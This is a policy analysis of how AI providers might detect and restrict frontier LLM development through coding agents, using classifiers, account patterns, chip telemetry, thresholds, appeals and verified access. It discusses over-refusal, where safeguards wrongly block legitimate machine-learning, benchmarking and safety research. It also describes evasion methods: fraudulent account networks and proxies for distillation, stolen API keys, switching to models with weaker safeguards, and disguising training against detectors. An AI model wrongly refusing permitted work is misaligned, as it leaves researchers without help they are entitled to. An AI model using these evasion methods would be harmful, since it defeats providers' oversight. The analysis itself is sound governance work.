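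A classifier that recognized machine learning perfectly would still often be wrong about which requests to restrict. Of the eight cases used earlier to compare definitions, it would wrongly flag the travel site's reranker, the protein model and the interpretability study. It could miss the cluster scheduler, whose code moves jobs around without training anything, and the contractor's programming tasks, which may look like ordinary software tests. It would be right about the billing page and probably the attention kernel. It would be right about the bank's test harness only if comparing chatbots doesn't count as machine learning. It would get two or three of the eight cases right, while a provider that restricted nothing would get five right.

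To measure a classifier's accuracy properly, a provider needs sessions whose purpose it knows from some source other than the text. Anthropic's test of defensive coding instead sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model judge from each session whether the work was purely defensive. That may be adequate when an attack is visible in the code. For AI research, the grader would lack the same facts that the classifier lacks, so both could mistake the protein laboratory for a frontier developer, and the test would count the block as correct.

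Anthropic's own engineers' sessions are a good source of restricted examples, and universities and companies with known projects could volunteer permitted ones. Anthropic would first have to remove the names of internal tools and clusters from its sessions, or the classifier might learn to recognize Anthropic's code instead of frontier development. The classifier would also need examples from other developers' systems, but those developers have little reason to share them.

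## Detecting research use from accounts and computing clusters

When two customers send identical requests, their other sessions could help tell them apart. So could information about who each customer is, who owns it, where it operates, how many chips it uses and what is running on them. Different companies hold these records, and usually none has all of them.

### Patterns across an organization's sessions

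The university laboratory with the stalled training job looked like a frontier developer because its agent never opened the file that loads the protein sequences. Over a month, somebody there will probably want help with that file. If each session has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing what data the model is trained on, the chance that at least one of 60 sessions reveals it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. More sessions would not help if the loading code is in a separate project where nobody uses the agent.

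A longer record also shows how a project develops. A team building a large language model might test a launch script on 8 chips, then 64, then several thousand, and come back for weeks to restart failed jobs and compare saved versions. A travel site is more likely to train its reranker in a day and go back to working on its booking pages. The provider can also count how often its classifier flags each customer. Since Anthropic expected its original safeguard to affect very few organizations, a customer flagged regularly would stand out.

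Treating an organization as one person can easily lead to mistakes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 programmers, and a team of ten does restricted work. If the provider averages usage over the whole bank, it will barely notice the team. If it restricts the whole bank, the other 9,990 programmers lose help because of work they had no part in. Judging each project separately avoids both mistakes, but the customer decides how to divide its work into projects.

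Long histories also take time to review, and filtering them automatically can discard real problems. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents gives some idea of this trade-off, although that system looks for misbehaving models, not rivals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), automated stages filter the logs so that researchers read about 50 sessions a week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

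### How Anthropic found large-scale distillation

The best-documented case of detection by usage pattern involves distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, a request any business might make. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

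Anthropic had to establish that the accounts belonged together. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Internet addresses and request metadata (details attached to a request, separate from its text) then helped link the accounts to a company. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies that had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms confirmed the link.

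The campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
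| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Traffic per account was often modest. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges, or roughly 860 per account, which is a lot for a person but not for a coding agent. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through its network in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A limit on each account's traffic would have missed Moonshot entirely, so detecting it required links between accounts.

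Those links can also mislead. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, probably without the customers' knowledge. One customer, an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. A session's text can therefore describe someone who has no relationship with the account holder.

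### Why research use is harder to find

A distiller needs many answers because they are its training data, while a researcher may need only one, such as the cause of a crash. Ten engineers on a frontier project would send about as much traffic as ten engineers anywhere else, and their requests would be as varied as their work. Distillers also tend to repeat instructions, whereas research use has no common phrase to search for. Alibaba, for example, added the same prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Anthropic could search for that prompt.

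The companies in these cases also had to hide, because Anthropic does not sell to them. Their false names, disposable email addresses and rented internet connections were themselves evidence. A frontier developer in a country where Anthropic sells its models, or a contractor, could open an account under its own name and leave none of these traces.

Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its infrastructure for model development, create training environments and study model designs. Zhipu used Claude to score and filter its training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. But all three were also collecting or processing Claude's answers for distillation, and Anthropic does not say whether it would have noticed the research without the distillation. The easiest way to find research use may be to identify a frontier developer by other means and then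 review its activity.

These cases show that restricting one model can move the activity to others. When Zhipu tried to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills, the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A frontier developer that Fable blocks could likewise take its training code to another model. The cases don't test Fable's restriction on frontier LLM development, however, because nearly all the misuse in the report involved weaker Claude models.

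### Who the customer is

A provider knows who signed the contract, who pays and where requests appear to come from. It can also ask for identity documents and look up owners in company registers. This information is most useful for excluding a known group, such as the Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic bars. Anthropic can also require identity verification from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

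The owner of an account can be hard to identify. Anthropic found that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Most accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Some proxy services use stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. A stolen key defeats an identity check because the provider has verified the real customer, but somebody else is sending the requests.

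A mistaken account label can also affect a very large amount of traffic. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't check the work of outside contractors rating its models' answers, because the traffic was flagged as "internal use". The error lasted almost a year and covered about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people. A provider that exempted a university or a trusted company from a restriction on AI research would run the same risk if the exemption label were also applied to other users.

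A provider can correctly identify a customer and still not know what the customer is doing. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Identity is more useful when combined with the content of a request. In May, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The application suggested that civilians were running the project, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated because of that combination and discovered a platform serving dozens of researchers in regions where it does not sell Claude.

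Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that a classifier alone cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work with both good and bad uses, and that providers also need information about accounts and institutions. This applies at least as strongly to AI research, where the code itself is harmless.

### What the customer's chips are doing

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, even if its code looks ordinary. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company knows how many are rented, for how long and who pays. Those records alone would rule out most customers, but they would not show what the chips are doing. A customer with 8,000 chips could be forecasting the weather or running a finished chatbot for the public.

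Cloud companies typically already collect a lot of general information about customers' jobs, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), but it was still unclear whether they could use it to classify the jobs reliably. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for a large number of chips, steady use near their maximum speed, and the communication patterns that result from dividing a model among them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites early classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, but warns that the result might not carry over to frontier training on a commercial cloud.

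Rahman and Tajdari (2026) provide better evidence in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They tried to recognize training without seeing any code or data, by recording nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Training should differ from inference because it takes more computation for each piece of text. A finished model makes one forward pass through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much in total.

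Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, the classifier caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. The researchers then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with inference or limiting the chip's speed, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It still caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. Its worst result was 43 percent, on a single-chip disguise designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The results are encouraging for large runs, but the largest tests used only eight chips, so applying the results to a cluster of thousands is an extrapolation.

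Even a perfect training detector would put the protein laboratory and the frontier developer in the same category, because both train models. To separate them, the cloud company would also have to consider the number of chips and the length of the run. Checking how precisely the chips store numbers would not help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large language models at low precision, although people sometimes assume that training needs greater precision than inference.

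A developer could also rent 500 chips from each of ten cloud companies. The same report advises an inspector to assume that one organization may be coordinating jobs that seem to belong to different customers. Splitting a single training run across companies is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but separate experiments can easily run at different companies.

Private clusters are a bigger problem because an owner can forge the chips' readings or replay old ones, while a renter normally cannot alter the readings that the cloud company collects. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on the owner's readings by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of electrical current, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent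 accuracy. Training was recognizable mainly by the brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's parameters.

Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, a developer would need more than three times as many chips to finish in the same time. However, the tests covered only one chip, and the detection method requires physical access to the hardware. A treaty might give inspectors that access, but a company selling a coding agent has no way to get it from a customer with a private cluster.

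Small experiments can go unnoticed even on a rented cluster. Eight H100-class chips running for a day at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/350,000 of California's threshold for a frontier model. Thousands of university groups use that much computing, so the amount would not distinguish them from a frontier developer trying out an idea.

Even when a cloud company recognizes a frontier training run, someone has to connect it to coding sessions that the coding agent's provider sees and the cloud company doesn't. The developer might also rent the chips under one company's name and use the agent under another's.

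### Records that customers want to keep private

Analyzing long-term patterns requires keeping records, which many customers object to. In June, Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage rule for Fable and Mythos that applied even to businesses whose contracts had previously kept it from storing anything. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each access.

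Less than three months later, Anthropic relaxed the requirement after complaints from large customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). OpenAI had already announced a system for checking its frontier models' traffic without retaining prompts and answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that, under the new arrangement, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, control the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Anthropic planned to introduce the arrangement in phases and to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until it was available to them.

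Automated review should work well for detecting distillation, where repetition and volume matter more than the meaning of any one request. It is less suited to detecting AI research, because someone may have to read the code to learn, for example, that a model's vocabulary consists of amino acids, and a customer with confidential code may not allow that. The provider could keep only a few facts about each session, such as the largest number of chips mentioned and whether the model handles language. These records would take up little space and expose little code, and the provider could keep them for longer than 30 days, which is useful because a large training project can last for months. But if the software recorded a fact wrongly, nobody could check it against the original text.

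Some customers want privacy to hide what they are doing. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a service with no data retention to conceal its users' requests. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the operator returned within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through other companies with no-retention contracts.

Resale through other clouds divides the records further. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says its retention and safeguard policies apply wherever it offers these models, including on other companies' clouds. But Amazon and Google keep the conversations that pass through their own clouds, so if a developer used both clouds and Anthropic's own service, each company would hold only part of its history. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with cloud companies and other AI developers, which works for internet addresses and payment details.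 Evidence of research use would be harder to share because much of it is customers' code.

A company such as Amazon that both resells Claude and rents out chips might hold both a customer's coding sessions and their cluster records. It would be in the best position to connect them, but customers may strongly object if it does so without their consent.

### A 200-person firm, from flag to judgment

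Suppose a 200-person firm sells software that reads insurance claims, and its 60 programmers use a coding agent with a restriction like Fable's. The classifier flags a session where the agent is fixing code that splits a model across many chips. The firm might be training a frontier language model, or it might be training something smaller with the same open-source library that frontier developers use.

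Over the past 30 days, the firm had 6,000 sessions, and the classifier flagged 90 of them, or 1.5 percent. All 90 came from five programmers working on one project, so the provider has no reason to restrict the firm's other 55 programmers. But the project now looks more suspicious. Its model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which suggests that it is trained on language rather than proteins or images, and the number of chips in its launch script has risen from 8 to 512 in three weeks.

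Next, the provider checks who the firm is. It has paid from the same corporate account for two years, its programmers connect from its own offices, and its founders own most of it. A frontier developer owns 10 percent. A rule based on majority ownership would not cover that stake, but the investor might still receive the model or learn from the work. The provider asks the firm what it is building, who will use it and how much computing it has rented.

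The firm replies that it is training a language model on claims documents for its own product, and sends a contract for 512 chips for six weeks. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and achieves 40 percent of that, the whole run will use

512 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations,

which is less than 1 percent of California's threshold. With the firm's permission, the cloud company confirms the size of the rental and reports that the chips have been training steadily since it began. The provider then returns to the flagged sessions and finds that the tests used to compare saved versions of the model consist mostly of questions about insurance claims.

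The provider should conclude that this is probably not frontier LLM development and let the project use the full model. The amount of computing supports that conclusion but could not establish it alone, because 512 chips are enough for experiments that would help a frontier developer. The insurance tests are stronger evidence, since the investor would have little use for them. Suppose the sessions had instead shown the five programmers comparing general training methods on dozens of small models, with no mention of insurance. The same 512-chip contract would then have been consistent with research for the investor, and the provider would have had good reason to keep the restriction.

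The provider could still be wrong. The firm might have a second cluster it did not mention, or it might pass its training code to the investor after the project ends. Neither would show up in the sessions, the company register or the cloud company's records for this rental.

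## Setting the threshold and correcting wrong blocks

A provider cannot investigate every flag as thoroughly as it investigated the insurance firm's, so for most requests it relies on a threshold, the score above which its classifier flags a request. A lower threshold catches more restricted work but also flags more legitimate work. The effect on legitimate users depends on how many are wrongly flagged and who they are.

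### A million requests

Suppose a coding agent receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 300 are restricted. That is 0.03 percent, the same share of traffic that Anthropic expected its original safeguard to affect. Suppose also that the classifier catches 270 of the restricted requests, a recall of 90 percent, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,700, or about 1,000. Only 270 of its roughly 1,270 flags would be right, a precision of 21 percent. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent, or about 100 requests, its precision would be 73 percent.

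Suppose also that 5 percent of requests are for machine learning engineering, and that all the wrong flags fall on those 50,000 requests because they most resemble the restricted work. The classifier then wrongly flags 2 percent of them. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a session of 50 such requests is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 0.01% wrongly flagged |
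|---|---|---|
| Restricted requests caught | 270 | 270 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Precision | 21% | 73% |
| Machine learning requests wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50-request sessions with at least one wrong flag | 64% | 10% |
| Machine learning requests answered by the fallback model | 38% | 5% |

The last row assumes that users never switch back after a fallback, so a wrong flag on the tenth request also affects the 40 requests after it.

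Fifty requests is a realistic session length. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counts 355,942 tool calls in the 5,851 sessions of *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding-agent sessions recorded from developers at work. That is about 61 calls per session. Each call normally leads to another request, although agents sometimes make several calls at once, and a few very long sessions may raise the average.

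Wrong flags within a session are unlikely to be independent, because the agent sends its whole history with every request, so a file that triggers one flag can trigger the next. At the other extreme, the classifier might wrongly flag every request in some sessions and none in the rest. At the higher error rate, only 2 percent of machine learning sessions would have a wrong flag, but the full model would be unavailable throughout those sessions. The true figure lies between 2 and 64 percent, and a provider can find it by counting the sessions that have at least one wrong flag.

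The provider in this example could truthfully say that it wrongly flags one request in a thousand, but that average includes 950,000 requests for web pages, payroll software and other work that the classifier never flags. The errors could also be more concentrated than the example assumes. If they all fell on the fifth of machine learning engineering that uses many chips, which includes the university laboratory's work on the protein model, the classifier would wrongly flag 10 percent of requests in that group, and almost every 50-request session there would have a wrong flag.

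### How much coding work is machine learning

The 5 percent is an assumption, because a reliable figure for machine learning's share of coding-agent requests is hard to find. Public code gives some clues. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated that 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Adoption spanned many topics and programming languages, so agents are in general use. But the estimate counts projects, so a project with a single agent-written change counts as much as one that agents write almost entirely.

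In *A Domain-Level Empirical Characterization of AI-Authored Pull Requests*, Jie, Ke and Lyu sorted 2,000 code changes proposed by agents into 15 domains, including machine learning and GPU computing. They found too few GPU changes to analyze, which suggests that chip-level code is a small part of what agents write in public. But their sample doesn't show the overall mix, because they drew equal numbers of open and closed proposals from a dataset in which more than 92 percent were closed. The labels are also uncertain. A language model assigned them, and in a test on 100 changes it chose exactly the same set of labels as people did only 40 percent of the time. Neither study covers private work, which is presumably most of what frontier developers do.

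The companies that run coding agents have much better records. Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) introduced a classifier that labels each conversation by what it produces. Adding a label for machine learning engineering would let the company publish the missing figure for that work's share of use without exposing anyone's code.

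A provider measuring the base rate of AI research among uses of its coding agent should leave out its own staff, who build frontier models and would inflate the rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed use of OpenAI's Codex separately for outside individuals, outside organizations and OpenAI's own workers. The provider would also have to repeat the measurement often, since the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

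For frontier LLM development, the best available figure is still Anthropic's forecast that the safeguard would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. That share could include work flagged by mistake and leave out restricted work that the classifier misses.

How often the classifier wrongly flags people who do machine learning depends heavily on machine learning's share of requests, which is unknown. If that share were 2 percent instead of 5, the same 1,000 wrong flags would affect 5 percent of their requests and, if errors were independent, 92 percent of their 50-request sessions. If the share were 10 percent, the flags would affect 1 percent of their requests and 39 percent of those sessions.

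### Choosing a threshold

In the example, wrong flags fall tenfold while recall stays at 90 percent, which would take a better classifier. A provider that only raises the threshold on its current classifier will also miss more restricted work.

Suppose a higher threshold cuts wrong flags from 1,000 to 100 but also reduces the restricted requests caught from 270 to 180. The lower threshold catches 90 more restricted requests but produces 900 more wrong flags, or ten for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if missing one restricted request does more harm than ten wrong flags. A provider can compare any two thresholds this way, but it has to judge how much harm each kind of mistake does.

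In biology, a single answer might help someone make a weapon, so a provider can reasonably accept many wrong flags to block it. A missed request for training code might save a frontier developer a few hours. The provider also gets more chances to notice, because the developer will need help again. If the classifier catches 60 percent of restricted requests, as it does at the higher threshold, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). The real chance is higher, because a developer who has learned to disguise one request can probably disguise the next. Even so, a provider can tolerate a lower recall for AI research than for biology and rely on account records to find persistent users.

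This makes a wide safety margin harder to justify for AI research than for cybersecurity, where Anthropic chose one for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable of attacks. The provider should set a higher threshold if a flag leads to a refusal than if it only adds a line to a log. It could also use two thresholds, logging requests above the lower one and using fallback only above the higher one. In the example, this would interrupt 100 legitimate requests instead of 1,000, and reviewers could still find the other 90 restricted requests in the log.

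### Safety research and academic work

Understanding AI reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5, critics worried the restriction would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. These concerns were mostly predictions. Researchers could not have documented wrong blocks while the safeguard was hidden, and well-documented cases since then are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that wrong blocks are rare, because a researcher who gets a decent answer from Opus may carry on without complaining. Goldman quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, as calling Fable's safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

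Benchmarking is difficult even with a visible fallback, because some of the answers come from another model. In Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, the model scored zero on any task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where the safeguards intervened. On other tests, an Opus model completed the task after an intervention. Anthropic says these interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. A university comparing several models would have to report which model answered each question, and its results would partly measure the classifier.

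A block can also disrupt automated research more than it disrupts a conversation. In the June test that found blocks concentrated in biology, a blocked request returned an error instead of an ordinary refusal. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that where one agent directs several others, a single such error can halt the whole job. Academics who left an interpretability study running overnight could find in the morning that it had stopped after an hour.

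### Warnings, logs, fallback and appeals

The provider can warn the user that a request looks restricted but still let the full model respond. The warning delays an honest user by a few seconds and can include a question about what the project is for. A frontier developer can ignore the warning or lie, so it gives little protection by itself, but the provider can check any answer later.

Logging also lets the full model answer, and it saves the session for review. VKTR reports that Anthropic wanted 30-day retention partly to reduce false positives. A longer record may show a purpose that the flagged session did not. But a frontier developer keeps access to the full model until someone reads the log, and some customers object to having their sessions stored.

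Fallback switches the user to another model at once. An honest user loses the difference between the two models, which is small for many tasks but large for some machine learning work. mkotlikov points out that people can recover from a visible wrong block by finding another way to do the job.

Anthropic advises users that after a block, editing the earlier message before retrying on Fable often helps. But a rival probing the classifier also sends a series of slightly reworded requests, so a researcher who follows this advice may look more suspicious. A provider that gives the advice should not count a few retries against an account.

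An appeal would be better for both users and Anthropic, but Anthropic's help page offers only a feedback button for blocks related to frontier LLM development. The company uses this feedback to improve its classifiers. The page includes no promise of a decision on the user's own case and no deadline.

A useful appeal would let the user explain the project and choose which files a reviewer may read. The reviewer should rule on the whole project, because if a ruling covered only one request, the same code could be flagged again the next day. In the example, the 50,000 machine learning requests make up 1,000 sessions. If each project has 20 sessions, 50 rulings would cover all 50,000 requests. The provider should also refund what it charged for requests it wrongly refused.

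Successful appeals would also help fix the classifier, since they supply sessions whose purpose someone has checked against evidence from outside the session. These sessions would be a biased sample, because people with small problems rarely appeal and dishonest users sometimes do.

### Verified access

Verified access programs can prevent wrong blocks by approving users in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI already run such programs for cybersecurity and biology. In 2025, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from certain classifiers, checking whether their organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. The programs have since become more formal.

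Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks that test an organization's defenses. Specialized Access covers attacks on the most critical systems, such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organization to describe a research purpose that fits its mission and to name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

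| Program | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cybersecurity, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Identity, description of the work, basic security controls | Two days |
| Anthropic cybersecurity, Red Team Access | Organizations | Stricter controls and proof of an established testing team or firm | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic cybersecurity, Specialized Access | Organizations | Authority to test critical systems, and work that Red Team Access does not allow | None |
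| OpenAI biology | Organizations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, controls against insider misuse | None given |
| Anthropic frontier LLM development | No program found | | |

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. OpenAI is offering Astra's stronger cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then through its Daybreak program, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*.

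As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have a program for AI development. Its sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, mentions only cybersecurity and the life sciences, as does the November launch announcement for Fable 5.2. The cybersecurity program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved security team that also trains models would still face the restriction on frontier LLM development.

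Reviewers in an exemption program for AI development would need to learn what each project is building. The applicant's character and computer security would matter less than they do in existing programs. Anthropic lets a verified security tester write attacks because it trusts the tester to do dangerous work responsibly, whereas the protein laboratory needs an exemption because its work is not what Anthropic meant to restrict.

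Several features of the cybersecurity program would work well for AI development. A company can assign access to one workspace or role, so a bank could get an exemption for a ten-person team without exempting 10,000 programmers. Red Team Access is limited to 75 people, all on the team named in the application. Applicants need separate approvals for work for their own organization and work for customers. Under the same rule, a contractor approved to train its own small model would have to apply again before building training environments for someone else.

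Verified access can improve precision without any change to the classifier. Suppose exempt projects send 60 percent of the machine learning requests in the example, and none of those requests are restricted. Wrong flags would fall from 1,000 to 400, and precision would rise from 21 to 40 percent.

### Who should qualify

Scientific modeling is the easiest case. The protein laboratory can show its data, its grant and its model's small vocabulary, and a frontier developer would have trouble faking all of these for long. A provider could approve such projects within days and review them again if the model begins to handle ordinary language.

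Product teams should qualify for an exemption when they can show that they are building something for a particular use. The travel site would rarely need one, but the insurance firm would, and it could offer its chip rental contract and its tests as evidence. Approval should cover a stated model and amount of computing and expire when the project ends, because the firm could later use the same cluster for something else.

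University researchers are easy to identify, and the more consistent policy is to exempt their projects unless the university is itself training a model near the frontier or doing the work for a company that is. Anthropic says that its restriction should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and published work reaches people who study safety. The drawback is that published work also reaches frontier developers. A group that publishes a better way to train language models may help them more than a contractor who fixes one company's code, so a provider that cared only about slowing the frontier would refuse that group.

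Safety researchers have the strongest claim to an exemption, but they are the hardest to check because a study of how to make a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product. Some safety experiments need large models and many chips, so they resemble frontier work more than most academic projects do. A provider could ask for a research plan, require the team to keep its work separate from product development, and favor teams that study existing open models. A safety team at a rival frontier developer could meet the first two conditions, but the provider would have little way of knowing whether the team shared its training code with colleagues who build products.

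Anthropic's existing support for safety researchers does not solve this. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes free credits, usually worth $1,000, for work on safety topics that the company considers a priority. The program does not exempt researchers from the usage policy or explain rejections to applicants. Researchers who need an exemption, for example to attack a model's defenses, can get one only if they already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee, who can start an internal approval process. This is reasonable for a few trusted partners, but it is a poor model for a general program because it favors people with connections at the company.

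### Who should decide

In the existing programs, the provider decides who has access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw cybersecurity access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI keeps similar powers over biology access. A hospital or a security firm can usually accept this because the provider gains nothing by refusing it. But a company that trains language models may be applying to a competitor, which could gain by refusing it.

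The provider would then benefit from some wrong refusals. If Anthropic's best models produced much of the speedup that METR estimated at the company, keeping them from a rival could greatly benefit Anthropic, so even an honest refusal would look self-interested. Applying would also be risky for the rival, because it would have to reveal what it is building, who is working on it and how many chips it has.

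An independent reviewer could address both problems. Applicants would send their evidence to the reviewer, and the provider would receive only the decision, the scope of the exemption and its expiry date. Anthropic's identity checks are a limited precedent. An outside company, Persona, holds the customer's identity document and selfie, but Anthropic can access them when needed, for instance during an appeal. A reviewer of AI projects would have to keep applicants' files closed to the provider.

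A reviewer that depends on one provider for its income might favor that provider, so several providers should share the cost and pay the same amount whatever the reviewer decides. A provider would still need to act quickly if an exempt account began training a much larger model than its holder had described. It could suspend the exemption first, then give the reviewer a week to confirm or reverse that decision.

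Government officials could decide on applications instead, as they already help do for Specialized Access. They are better able to judge Anthropic's national-security argument, since they may know who is behind a foreign company. But they would gain control over who can do machine learning with the best tools, and they might favor domestic companies. Consulting them on applications that raise a specific security concern would make more sense than sending them every university project.

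A provider can decide most applications itself. For example, it can approve the protein laboratory because the two do not compete. It could send an application to the independent reviewer when the applicant develops or sells language models, or appeals a refusal.

### The figures a provider should publish

Anthropic's public figures on errors are mostly relative. Its announcement of Fable 5.1 gives the same 60 percent for the fall in cybersecurity false positives and for the fall in interventions, although interventions include correct blocks. A fall of 60 percent could also mean a fall from 5 percent of sessions to 2, or from 0.5 percent to 0.2. For frontier LLM development, Anthropic has published no error rate at all. A provider should publish at least these figures:

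- **Wrong flags by kind of work.** The provider should give separate rates for protein models, small language models, rerankers, cluster management and ordinary programming, with the number of requests behind each rate. It should date the figures and name the classifier version, because it can change the classifier without changing the model.
- **Sessions and organizations affected.** It should report the share of machine learning sessions with at least one wrong flag, how much of the remaining work went to the fallback model, and the rate for the most affected 1 percent of organizations.
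- **Precision.** The provider can draw a random sample of flags and establish each project's purpose from evidence outside the session. With 400 flags and a precision of 21 percent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Two people should judge each case separately, and the provider should report how often they agree. When Jie and colleagues had people cross-check labels for types of code, agreement was initially only 0.73.
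- **Recall.** Random sampling will not work here. In the example, the classifier misses 30 restricted requests among almost a million that it does not flag, so a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.3 of them on average. The provider should instead test the classifier on sessions it knows to be frontier development, and report plain and disguised ones separately.
- **Loss of ability.** It should compare the full model with the fallback model on machine learning tasks that it means to permit, so that users know what a wrong flag costs them.
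- **Appeals and applications.** The provider should publish how many it received, how long decisions took and how many succeeded, with separate figures for applicants that compete with it.

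## Writing the distinction into an agreement

Anthropic can rewrite its restriction at any time, and a customer who dislikes the change can try another company. A government may not have that choice if it has already given up something, such as a plan to build its own frontier model, in exchange for coding help. It will want terms that neither the provider nor the provider's government can change alone.

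The two sides would have to settle five things: what access the recipient gets, which uses they reserve (withhold from the recipient), who decides whether a piece of work is reserved, how users get mistakes corrected, and how the list of reserved uses changes as techniques spread. Export rules, benefit-sharing proposals and draft treaties each deal with some of these, but their drafters mostly had chips or large training runs in mind, not coding agents.

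### The access a recipient would get

Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI treat access partly as a reason to sign an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, suggests that sharing AI technology could attract countries that are not at the forefront of developing it. Leading countries might also favor sharing to increase their global market share.

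*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train a frontier model together and describes two ways to deliver it. Users in participating countries could send requests to a central service, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed organization in each country, which would serve local users.

With a central service, the provider sees every request and can run a classifier, but the recipient has to trust a foreign company with its code and could lose access suddenly. With a transferred model, the recipient's code stays in its own country and its access is more secure. However, a local organization then enforces the restriction, and its government may not want strict enforcement. Anyone who copied the model's parameters could also run it without the restriction.

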